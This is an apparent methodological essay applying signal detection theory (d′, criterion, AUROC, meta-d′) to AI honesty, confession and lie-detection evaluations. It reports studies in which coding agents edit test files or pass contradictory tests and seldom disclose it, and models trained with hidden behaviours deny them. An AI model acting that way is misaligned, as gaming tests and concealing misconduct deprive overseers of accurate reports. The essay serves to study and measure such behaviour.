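# Separating response bias from genuine discrimination in AI honesty and confession evaluations

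## Response bias and sensitivity in yes-or-no evaluations

Many honesty evaluations of language models ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model lied or cheated on its task. Researchers report the share of yes answers as a measure of honesty, or of skill at catching dishonesty. But a yes may reflect either what actually happened or a general readiness to say yes. The share therefore combines sensitivity, the ability to tell true cases from false ones, with response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the truth is.

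Signal detection theory separates response bias from sensitivity. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists then applied it to perception, memory and diagnosis. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection among its uses, with lies as the "signal" and truths as the "noise". They also describe jury research in which the wording of instructions on reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict (response bias) but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones (sensitivity).

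### Who gives the answer, and what makes it true

In a self-report evaluation, a researcher asks a model yes-or-no questions about its own behaviour and checks the answers against what the model really does. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, wrote such questions at the UK's AI Security Institute for "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour. One privately assumed that every user was female and denied knowing the user's gender. For this type of model, they wrote 78 questions about gender and 80 control questions on topics the training had not touched, such as the user's age or hair colour. Ordinary models have no planted behaviour, so researchers have to observe how they behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' accounts of themselves with their behaviour in tests and found an average correlation of only +0.04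 for direct self-report. On two of the test sets, the models almost always denied misbehaviour.

In a confession evaluation, the researcher asks a model to own up to a particular thing it has done. The simplest version comes from *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which uses 385 school-level questions. Each question appears twice, once with a correct reply from the assistant and once with a false one, and the user then asks whether the reply was true. The event can be more serious with software agents. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. They counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the test file, or if its solution passed the contradictory test after they had restored the original files. Three of the five models in the main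 study cheated in 65% to 86% of episodes, and they clearly disclosed the conflict in 27%.

In lie detection, the "yes" comes from a detector rather than from the model under test. The detector may be a second language model that reads the first one's written reasoning, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the first model's internal activity. Whether a model lied is harder to establish than whether it edited a test file. Cooney and colleagues adopt a definition under which a model lies when it makes a false statement while believing it to be false, so a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The truth is also hard to establish in human lie detection. *Psychological Science Can Improve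 Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) points out that courts may misclassify polygraph subjects and that even confessions may be untrue.

Whether "yes" counts as a confession depends on the question. In *Spilling the Beans*, the user asks whether the previous answer was true, so a confession starts with "No". In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), the question is whether the model said anything inaccurate or left out key facts, so a confession is a "Yes". That study also has a third category for replies that decline to give a definite answer. A model biased towards "no" would look frank under the first wording and evasive under the second.

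Language models can be biased towards either yes or no. People in surveys tend to agree with whatever the question asserts, which is called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this bias and instead found a tendency to answer "no". Rewording neutral either-or questions in English as yes-or-no questions raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%. When the question asked whether the model disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five models still gave more noes. These models are now old, and the study used only legal texts. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tested newer models on a different task, found some strongly biased towards yes and others strongly biased towards no. Below, "yes" means any answer that affirms the charge, whichever word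 the model uses.

### The four outcomes

Call a case guilty if the model really did lie, cheat or err, and clean if it did not. Two kinds of case and two possible answers make four outcomes:

| | Answer affirms the charge | Answer denies the charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilty case** | Hit | Miss |
| **Clean case** | False alarm (a false confession) | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of guilty cases in which the answer is yes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of clean cases in which the answer is yes. Both are needed, and together they describe performance completely, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F. Ozer and Nti's 27% disclosure figure is a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, because the tests contradicted the specification in every episode, so an agent had no opportunity to report a conflict that was not there.

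Suppose three models each go through a large set of guilty cases and an equally large set of clean ones. Model A confesses in 90% of the guilty cases and 50% of the clean ones, Model B in 50% and 10%, and Model C in 99% and 97%. An evaluation with only guilty cases would rank C first, A second and B last. But C confesses in nearly every case, guilty or clean, so its confessions give almost no information about whether it is guilty.

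### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory explains such figures in terms of overlapping ranges and a cutpoint. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. On their illustrative scale, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 can come from either kind of eye, so no rule based on pressure can avoid every error. The doctor picks a cutpoint, say 30, and diagnoses glaucoma at or above it. A lower cutpoint detects more cases but also misdiagnoses more healthy people.

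For a confession, the counterpart of eye pressure is whatever in the model's processing favors a yes. The theory assumes that this evidence can be reduced to a single quantity that varies from case to case, and that the model answers yes when the quantity exceeds a threshold. Nobody has to observe it. If the model can distinguish guilty cases from clean ones at all, the quantity will be higher on average in the guilty cases, and the two distributions will overlap to some degree.

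This example assumes that both distributions are normal with the same spread. The clean distribution is centred at 0, and the unit is one standard deviation. Model A says yes in half of the clean cases, so its threshold is 0. It also says yes in 90% of the guilty cases, so its guilty distribution is centred at 1.28. Model B says yes in 10% of the clean cases and half of the guilty ones, so its threshold and the centre of its guilty distribution are both at 1.28. The two models have equally good evidence and differ only in how much of it leads them to say yes. For Model C, the two distributions almost coincide, with centres 0.45 apart, and the threshold is −1.88, which nearly every case exceeds.

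### Sensitivity and criterion

The general formulas come from the same reasoning. They use a function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.5) = 0. Likewise z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. If the threshold is at x and the guilty distribution is centred at d′, then z(F) = −x and z(H) = d′ − x. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

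d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is sensitivity, the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. Zero means no discrimination at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the two centres:

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

At c = 0, the threshold favours neither answer. A negative c means a lenient threshold, which makes yes answers more likely, and a positive c means a strict one. Models A and B both have d′ = 1.28, but c is −0.64 for A and +0.64 for B. Model C has d′ = 0.45 and c = −2.10.

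C's sensitivity may look high for a model whose two rates are only two percentage points apart. This is because z stretches differences between rates near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 52% is a step of 0.05 on the z scale, compared with 0.45 for going from 97% to 99%. A handful of answers can therefore change d′ a lot when rates are near either end, which makes estimates from small samples unreliable.

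Both d′ and c can be calculated from published rates. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) asked language models to decide from a verified record whether a reporter was lying. In one pair of situations, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters identified the liar 93.4% of the time and cleared the honest reporter 84.4% of the time. Its hit rate was therefore 0.934 and its false-alarm rate 0.156. These rates give a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about −0.25, which means the model discriminated well but was somewhat biased towards accusation.

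More familiar scores do not separate sensitivity from bias. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the proportion of correct answers mixes the two, as does the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, is common in lie detection, but Models A and B both score 70% on it despite their opposite biases. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a real pair like this on a benchmark that tests whether a model uses a software tool when it should. The models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

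Balanced accuracy can also understate how well a model discriminates. If Model A had Model C's extreme threshold of −1.88 but its own evidence stayed the same, its balanced accuracy would drop from 70% to about 51%. A score near 50% may therefore mean that the model cannot tell the cases apart, or that it can but answers yes to nearly all of them.

Under this model, no threshold can produce a score reliably below chance. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and their answers often ordered the texts the wrong way round. A bias towards "human" moves the threshold equally for all texts, so it cannot make the evidence for "AI" stronger in human texts than in AI ones. A negative d′, if it is more than sampling error, means that the language model is using its evidence in reverse.

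### The ROC curve and AUROC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots Model A's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as its threshold moves from very strict to very lenient. The curve starts at the lower left, where the model never answers yes, and ends at the upper right, where it always does. Model B's result lies on the same curve, nearer the strict end. Model C's curve runs below it, close to the diagonal that represents guessing.

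The area under the curve, AUROC, sums up sensitivity in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case has more evidence against it than a randomly chosen clean one. Swets and colleagues explain it with mammograms: an area of 0.75 means that a radiologist who sees one scan with cancer and one without will pick the right one 75% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Where the equal-spread assumption holds, AUROC is the proportion of the standard bell curve below d′/√2. Here are the three models on all the measures:

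| Model | H | F | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| B | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 | 0.82 |
| C | 99% | 97% | 51% | 0.45 | −2.10 | 0.62 |

Yes-or-no answers give only one point on the ROC curve, and the rest has to be extrapolated. Researchers need graded answers to trace the curve. A six-step rating of guilt gives five points, one for each boundary between neighbouring ratings, and a detector with a continuous score gives many more. (When the ratings express confidence in one's own answer, a related measure, meta-d′, applies.) AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so it does not show which threshold a model uses. Cacioli (2026) notes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that two models with identical AUROC can have very different criteria and need different remedies.

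### When the spreads differ

The claim that A and B are equally sensitive assumes that evidence varies equally in cases with and without a signal, which one pair of rates cannot test. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) show in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* that when evidence varies more in the cases with a signal, d′ overstates the sensitivity of a strict observer and understates that of a lenient one. In their illustration, the signal distribution is 1.5 times as wide as the noise distribution and the true sensitivity is 1.18, but d′ is 1.33 with a strict threshold and 0.67 with a lenient one. The error also appears in 11 sets of data on human vision, where d′ averaged 1.85, compared with 1.36 for a measure that allows for unequal spread.

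That measure is dₐ, the distance between the centres divided by the root-mean-square of the two standard deviations. In the example, with the same ratio of 1.5, dₐ is about 1.51 for Model A and about 1.01 for Model B, so the two no longer tie and A is clearly the better judge.

There is some evidence of this problem in language models. Cacioli asked three small open models 8,000 factual questions over 168,000 trials, and used the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the measure of evidence. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions, and in the most extreme one the distribution for correct answers was nearly twice as wide as the one for wrong answers. The exact ratio may not carry over to confessions, since the questions were trivia. Still, a small difference in d′ between a model that confesses freely and one that rarely does is weak evidence that either is more sensitive.

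Experimenters might try to shift a model's threshold by changing its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. In Cacioli's study, raising the temperature moved this threshold, or criterion, but also increased AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15 over the full range, because temperature changes the answers themselves as well as the confidence in them. The share of correct answers fell.

### When a biased threshold is the right one

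Either A's leniency or B's strictness could be appropriate, because the best threshold depends on how common guilty cases are (the base rate) and how harmful each kind of error is. Swets and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with mammography. With a strict threshold, a radiologist might detect 80 of 100 cancers and raise false alarms for 20 of 100 healthy women. With a more lenient one, the radiologist might detect 95 of the cancers and raise false alarms for 50 of the healthy women. Accuracy is nearly the same in both cases (d′ is 1.68 and 1.64), so the choice between them depends almost entirely on the consequences.

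There is a formula for the choice. Let S be the height of the guilty distribution at the threshold divided by the height of the clean one, so that a large S means a strict threshold. The threshold with the highest expected value is the one at which

S = [P(clean) / P(guilty)] × [(benefit of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If guilty and clean cases are equally common, but being right about a guilty case is worth twice as much as being right about a clean one, S is ½ and the threshold should be lenient. If the stakes are equal but there are two clean cases for every guilty one, S is 2 and the threshold should be strict. When the spreads are equal, ln S = c × d′, so Model A's threshold corresponds to S = 0.44 and Model B's to S = 2.27. If both errors are equally bad, Model A's threshold is ideal when about 69% of cases are guilty, and Model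 B's when about 31% are.

Real misconduct may be much rarer than that. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 tasks. Model A would confess in 18 of those 20 tasks and falsely confess in 490 of the 980 clean ones. Model B would confess in 10 of the 20 and falsely in 98 of the clean tasks. About 3.5% of A's confessions would be true, compared with about 9% of B's and 2% of C's. C's figure equals the base rate, so a confession from C would give an overseer almost no new information.

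The ideal threshold falls as misses become worse relative to false alarms. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and correct answers carry no separate benefit, the formula gives S = 2.45, close to B's threshold. If a miss is 100 times as bad, S falls to 0.49 and A's threshold is nearly ideal, despite its 490 false confessions. A developer who investigates each confession by hand and one who only logs it could reasonably want different criteria from the same model.

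A test with equal numbers of guilty and clean cases is convenient for measuring sensitivity, but it does not establish which criterion suits a setting with a different mix. Models also do not adjust correctly when told the mix. Laubrock gave models a base rate and compared the shift in their answers with that of an ideal observer. Models with only their initial training on text shifted too little, and most of those trained further as assistants shifted too far.

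Making a model say yes more often can raise or lower its accuracy. Dong and colleagues trained models to act more readily, and the training did not significantly change their sensitivity. Accuracy rose for models that were initially too cautious and fell for those that were already too permissive.

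## Type-2 measures: judging one's own answers

When a model answers a quiz question, it makes a judgment about the world, which psychologists call a type-1 judgment. If a user then asks how sure it is, or whether it made a mistake, it has to judge whether its own answer was right, which is a type-2 judgment. Response bias can distort both. A model might express high confidence in nearly every answer, or admit a mistake whenever a user asks, and neither habit shows whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

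Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish metacognitive bias, sensitivity and efficiency. Bias is the overall tendency to report high confidence. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and efficiency is sensitivity relative to task performance. Efficiency needs its own measure because poor task performance limits sensitivity. Someone who guesses on every two-way question gets about half of them right by luck, and can't tell which ones, however good their self-knowledge.

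### Type-2 hits and false alarms

Two kinds of answer and two levels of confidence again make four outcomes:

| | High confidence | Low confidence, or an admission of error |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Type-2 hit | Type-2 miss |
| **Wrong answer** | Type-2 false alarm | Type-2 correct rejection |

These labels are the reverse of those for confessions, where a hit is an admission. In the type-2 literature, a hit is confidence in a right answer, so an honest admission of error is a correct rejection and a false admission is a miss.

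The type-2 hit rate, H₂, is the share of right answers that the model gives with high confidence, and the type-2 false-alarm rate, F₂, is the share of wrong answers that it gives with high confidence. If low confidence counts as an admission, the confession hit rate is 1 − F₂ and the confession false-alarm rate is 1 − H₂. Switching between the two conventions reverses the sign of the criterion but does not change sensitivity or AUROC.

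Researchers who record several levels of confidence can plot H₂ against F₂ at each level to get a type-2 ROC curve. The area under this curve, the type-2 AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

### Confidence as a second set of thresholds

Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, extend the threshold model to confidence. They measure evidence from the midpoint between the two distributions, so the centres lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2 and the threshold for a yes is c. After a yes, the observer compares the same evidence with a stricter threshold, c₂, and reports high confidence if the evidence exceeds that too. A separate threshold on the other side of c does the same job for no answers. If Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x, the rates for yes answers are:

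H₂ = Φ(d′/2 − c₂) / Φ(d′/2 − c)

F₂ = Φ(−d′/2 − c₂) / Φ(−d′/2 − c)

In their example, d′ is 2, c is 0 and the confidence thresholds are at −1 and +1. This gives an H₂ of 0.59 and an F₂ of 0.14.

Some researchers apply the ordinary sensitivity formula to these rates and report z(H₂) − z(F₂), or type-2 d′. The formula assumes that the evidence is normally distributed, with equal spread, for both right and wrong answers. Fleming and Lau explain that this assumption fails, citing Galvin and colleagues, who showed in 2003 that if the type-1 distributions are normal with equal spread, the type-2 distributions are far from normal and their spreads differ.

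The resulting error can be large. In Maniscalco and Lau's example, type-2 d′ is 1.30. It falls to 0.97 if the observer becomes more willing to express confidence, with thresholds at −0.25 and +0.25, and rises to 1.50 with thresholds at −2 and +2. The evidence is the same in all three cases, so type-2 d′ is affected by the bias it should remove.

The type-2 AUROC does not require assuming a shape for the distributions, but it depends on how well the observer does the task. For an ideal observer with c = 0 and a fine-grained confidence scale, the type-2 AUROC is about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.80 when d′ is 2. A model could therefore improve its score just by getting better at the quiz.

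### Estimating meta-d′

Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to correct for task performance. It is the type-1 sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. An ideal observer's confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 statements as true or false, half of them true. It gets 841 right and favours neither label, so its hit rate is 0.841, its false-alarm rate is 0.159, d′ is 2.0 and c is 0. It reports high confidence in 500 of the 841 right answers and 49 of the 159 wrong ones, in the same proportions for both labels. H₂ is therefore 0.59 and F₂ is 0.31.

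The next step is to try out values of meta-d′. For each one, the researcher sets the confidence thresholds so that the formulas give the observed H₂ of 0.59, and then reads off the F₂ they predict:

| Trial value of meta-d′ | Predicted F₂ |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.14 |
| 1.6 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.59 |

The observed F₂ of 0.31 corresponds to a meta-d′ of 1.2. Dividing this by the d′ of 2.0 gives the M-ratio, 0.6. An ideal observer with the same d′ would have been highly confident in about 23 of the wrong answers instead of 49. Fleming and Lau would interpret the M-ratio to mean that 40% of the evidence available for the answer was lost in making the confidence rating.

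Real data have more confidence levels, and the patterns for yes and no answers usually differ, so no single meta-d′ reproduces every rate exactly. Software searches for the meta-d′ and confidence thresholds that make the recorded ratings most probable, while keeping the thresholds in order and holding c/d′ at the value observed in the type-1 answers. Fleming's 2017 Bayesian version, *HMeta-d*, also gives a range of plausible values.

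Maniscalco and Lau fit the curves for yes and no answers together instead of pooling all answers into one curve. This matters when an observer is readier to be confident about one answer than the other. With d′ held at 2 and c at 0, moving the confidence thresholds from symmetric positions to −1.5 and +0.76 leaves F₂ at 0.14 but lowers H₂ from 0.59 to 0.54. A pooled curve would show this as a loss of sensitivity. Under meta-d′, the drop reflects only where the thresholds lie, though Maniscalco and Lau leave open which description is better.

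Maniscalco and Lau simulated observers whose evidence varied more for one kind of stimulus than for the other. A model with equal spreads still fitted the data well if it allowed metacognitive ability to differ between yes and no answers. Likewise, a model with unequal spreads fitted data well from simulated observers whose metacognitive ability did differ. Confidence ratings alone may therefore not show which explanation is right.

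### How well the measures hold up

Psychologists had largely assumed that these measures work as intended. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 of them on six data sets from people making two-choice judgments about what they saw. To check that each measure responds to metacognitive ability, Rahnev lowered confidence ratings by one point on some correct trials and raised them by one point on some incorrect ones. All 17 measures fell, and in one data set, altering 6% of trials cut the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.72.

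The measures differed more in how much other factors, such as task difficulty, affected them. Type-2 AUROC and meta-d′ both rose by more than two standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ to get the M-ratio removed most of this effect, leaving a fall of only 0.18 standard deviations. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrected, and the difference fell by 0.58 standard deviations.

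Metacognitive bias affected both type-2 AUROC and the M-ratio. When Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident overall, type-2 AUROC rose by about half a standard deviation and the M-ratio by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Bias towards one of the two type-1 answers had little visible effect on any measure, but that test had only ten participants.

Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as a default, with several conditions. The ratio becomes unstable when d′ is near zero, so d′ should be above about 1 (roughly 69% accuracy). Estimates from 50 trials were unreliable, and 100 is a sensible minimum. Mixing easy and hard questions can inflate the ratio, which is a particular concern for language models because benchmarks nearly always mix them.

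Rahnev also warns against taking the ratio too literally. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) gives the standard interpretation, in which a value below 1 means confidence has lost information and a value above 1 means it draws on information beyond what drove the answer. But mixed difficulty or confidence thresholds that vary from trial to trial can also produce either result.

### Meta-d′ in language models

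*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applies the method in the setting it was designed for. Three models from 2025 answered questions with two possible answers and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. In separate tasks, they judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each model completed 10,000 or 20,000 trials per task.

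| Model | Task | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Deleted word | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Deleted word | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
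| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Sentiment | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Deleted word | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1, but confidence carried a good deal of information in every case. DeepSeek's type-2 AUROC fell from 0.80 on the sentiment task to 0.57 on the deleted-word task while its M-ratio hardly changed, so its confidence became less useful mainly because its answers got worse. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher type-2 AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

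Part of the gap comes from the confidence scale. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d′ of 0.86 on the deleted-word task would have a type-2 AUROC of about 0.64 if it used a fine-grained scale, but Mistral's was 0.55. The models used the full five-point scale only for sentiment, and on the other tasks Mistral used two ratings almost exclusively. A type-2 AUROC computed from two ratings misses much of the area under the curve that meta-d′ reconstructs.

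Servajean and Servajean also told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5's criterion was −0.13 without a warning and −1.21 or +1.00 with one, depending on which answer was risky. In most comparisons d′ did not change meaningfully, although it differed by as much as 41% for GPT-5 on the deleted-word task. A warning about consequences can therefore greatly change how often a model gives each answer, usually with little effect on how well it discriminates.

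Other studies use the name meta-d′ for a simpler measure. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked models for confidence ratings on different numerical scales. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct. When the scale started at 60 instead of 0, the models' ratings clustered even more tightly near the top.

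Dai and Wang also report that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 improved the M-ratio of all seven models they tested. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, it rose from 0.82 to 0.89. But their formula for meta-d′, z(H₂) − z(F₂), is the formula for type-2 d′. They compute d′ from the same table of correctness against confidence, so the ratio does not compare confidence with a separate type-1 decision.

They also count a rating as high if it exceeds a fixed fraction of the scale, such as 0.9. With that cutoff, the lowest high rating is 91 on the 0–100 scale but 19 on the 0–20 scale, which is equivalent to 95. Type-2 d′ changes with the threshold, so this difference may explain some of the shorter scale's advantage. The clustering on round numbers does not depend on the formula.

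### Open-ended questions

A question such as "Who wrote this novel?" has no two-way type-1 decision, so it lacks the d′ that meta-d′ requires. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tried to apply the M-ratio to such questions, then withdrew it. The study adds a fourth model to the three in Cacioli's earlier work on unequal spreads, for a total of 224,000 trials. All four are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study again measures confidence as the probability that a model gave to its own answer.

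To get an M-ratio from these data, a researcher has to treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli and confidence as the response. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table, so their ratio stays near 1 whatever the model does. Small departures from 1 reflect unequal spreads. In Cacioli's data, ranking the models by M-ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by the ratio of the two spreads (a rank correlation of 0.95).

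*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) builds on the earlier version. It cites Cacioli's domain results to support a plan to find the subject area where a model monitors itself worst and train the model only in that area. If the M-ratios mainly reflect spread, they are a poor guide to which area needs training.

Cacioli's replacement comes from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The new measure is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, divided by the entropy of correctness:

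I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

The measure is 0 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if confidence predicts correctness perfectly. It doesn't require a two-choice task or assume normal distributions. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, Fitousi (2025) tested measures of this family on people matching faces.

The result is not comparable to the M-ratio, although Cacioli calls it a measure of efficiency. In the example of 1,000 true-or-false statements, the entropy of correctness is 0.63 bits and the confidence ratings reduce it by about 0.03 bits, giving a score of 0.05. The ideal observer with the same d′ and H₂ would score only 0.13. The measure does not correct for what the type-1 evidence made achievable, so it is closer to a measure of sensitivity. In Cacioli's data, it ranks the four models exactly as type-2 AUROC does.

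These are the corrected results at a temperature of 1, on questions from the TriviaQA set and, in the last column, the Natural Questions set:

| Model | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC | Information score | Information score (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
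| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The differences affect how much accuracy a model gains by answering selectively. If the Llama base model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident, its accuracy rises by 26 points to 74.0%. Gemma-2 gains only 17 points, to 80.1%. For all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology.

An earlier version of the study reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. This result came from a fault in the grading program, which compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. A check against 1,200 human judgments showed that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. It had understated Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 points, and after the correction Mistral's information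 score fell from the highest of the four models to the third highest.

The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness went from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, −0.80 means little, since a third of all possible orderings would give a correlation at least that strong in either direction. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected program rejected were right, and the rate varied between models. Cacioli's earlier figures on unequal spreads come from the same set of answers, so they may have the same fault.

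Marking errors of this kind can also distort confession studies. If a grader wrongly records an honest episode as cheating, the model's truthful denial counts as a miss. If the grader makes this mistake more often with one model than with another, the models will appear to differ in honesty.

### Applying the measures to confessions

Calculating meta-d′ requires two-choice questions with known answers, and the model must answer each one and rate its confidence in that answer. Some honesty evaluations could take this form. For example, a model could read another agent's transcript, decide whether the agent cheated, and rate its confidence in that verdict.

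Most confessions are about an act, such as editing a test file. The act is not a classification, so it has no d′, and M-ratio cannot be calculated. Whether the agent cheated can be treated as a type-1 question about its own behaviour, because it has two possible answers and a known truth. The right measures are ordinary d′ and c over guilty and clean cases, or AUROC if the answers are graded.

| What the model does | Measures that apply |
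|---|---|
| Answers a two-way question, then rates its confidence | Meta-d′, M-ratio, type-2 AUROC |
| Answers an open-ended question, then rates its confidence | Type-2 AUROC or information score, compared at similar accuracy |
| Acts, then says whether it misbehaved | d′ and c over guilty and clean cases |
| Acts, then rates how likely it is that it misbehaved | AUROC over guilty and clean cases |
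| Acts, says whether it misbehaved, then rates its confidence in that reply | d′ and c for the reply, meta-d′ for the confidence |

Errors and acts also differ in when an ideal observer would admit them. Maniscalco and Lau point out that someone who always picks the likelier of two answers should always think the chosen answer more likely right than wrong. If asked immediately whether the answer was probably wrong, such an observer would always say no, even when the answer was wrong. Admitting an error makes sense only if the observer has received new evidence or applies a stricter standard than "more likely than not". An agent that cheats needs neither to admit it, because it can have full evidence of what it is doing at the time.

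The model's behaviour also determines how many guilty cases there are, and which ones. The guilty and clean cases in *Spilling the Beans* are the same for every model, but in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks each agent produced its own set of guilty episodes. The hit rate depends on which cases are guilty, though not directly on how many. A model that cheats only in blatant ways may confess more reliably than one that cuts corners in doubtful cases, even if both are equally good at recognising what they have done. If a model rarely cheats, there are few guilty cases to count, and with only ten, one changed answer moves the hit rate by ten percentage points.

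A single overall self-assessment, such as a model's estimate of how often it lies, is even less informative. Fleming and Lau note that one rating cannot separate bias from sensitivity. A model that underestimates how often it lies may be reluctant to rate itself badly or unable to recognise its lies. Distinguishing the two requires the model to judge its answers case by case.

Lies distort type-2 measures even when the question has two possible answers. A model that knows the right answer, gives the wrong one and claims to be certain adds a type-2 false alarm, just as an honest but overconfident model would. Both behaviors lower meta-d′, so a low M-ratio could reflect either poor self-monitoring or concealment.

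## What published honesty and confession scores measure

Honesty evaluations usually report one summary figure instead of d′ and c. To check what that figure measures, we can calculate it for two imaginary models, one that always confesses and one that never does. Neither distinguishes guilty cases from clean ones, so a measure of sensitivity should score both at chance. In the formulas below, g is the share of guilty cases.

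### Rates from one kind of case

The simplest score is the hit rate, H. It is 100% for the model that always confesses and 0% for the one that never does, so it reflects both sensitivity and bias.

Ozer and Nti report a disclosure rate for 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated. The episodes come from the three cheating models in their main study and two added later. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a disclosure. A keyword search of the agents' final reports found 95 disclosures (20%). Two language models read the reports, and both judged that the agent had explained the conflict clearly in 142 episodes (30%) and at least partly in 259 (55%). Many partial disclosures used neutral wording, such as calling a wrong value a "calibration expectation".

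| Model | Cheating episodes | Clear disclosure | At least partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 14% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is fourth of the five on clear disclosure and second on partial disclosure. A stricter or looser coding rule can therefore change the same model's score, and even its rank.

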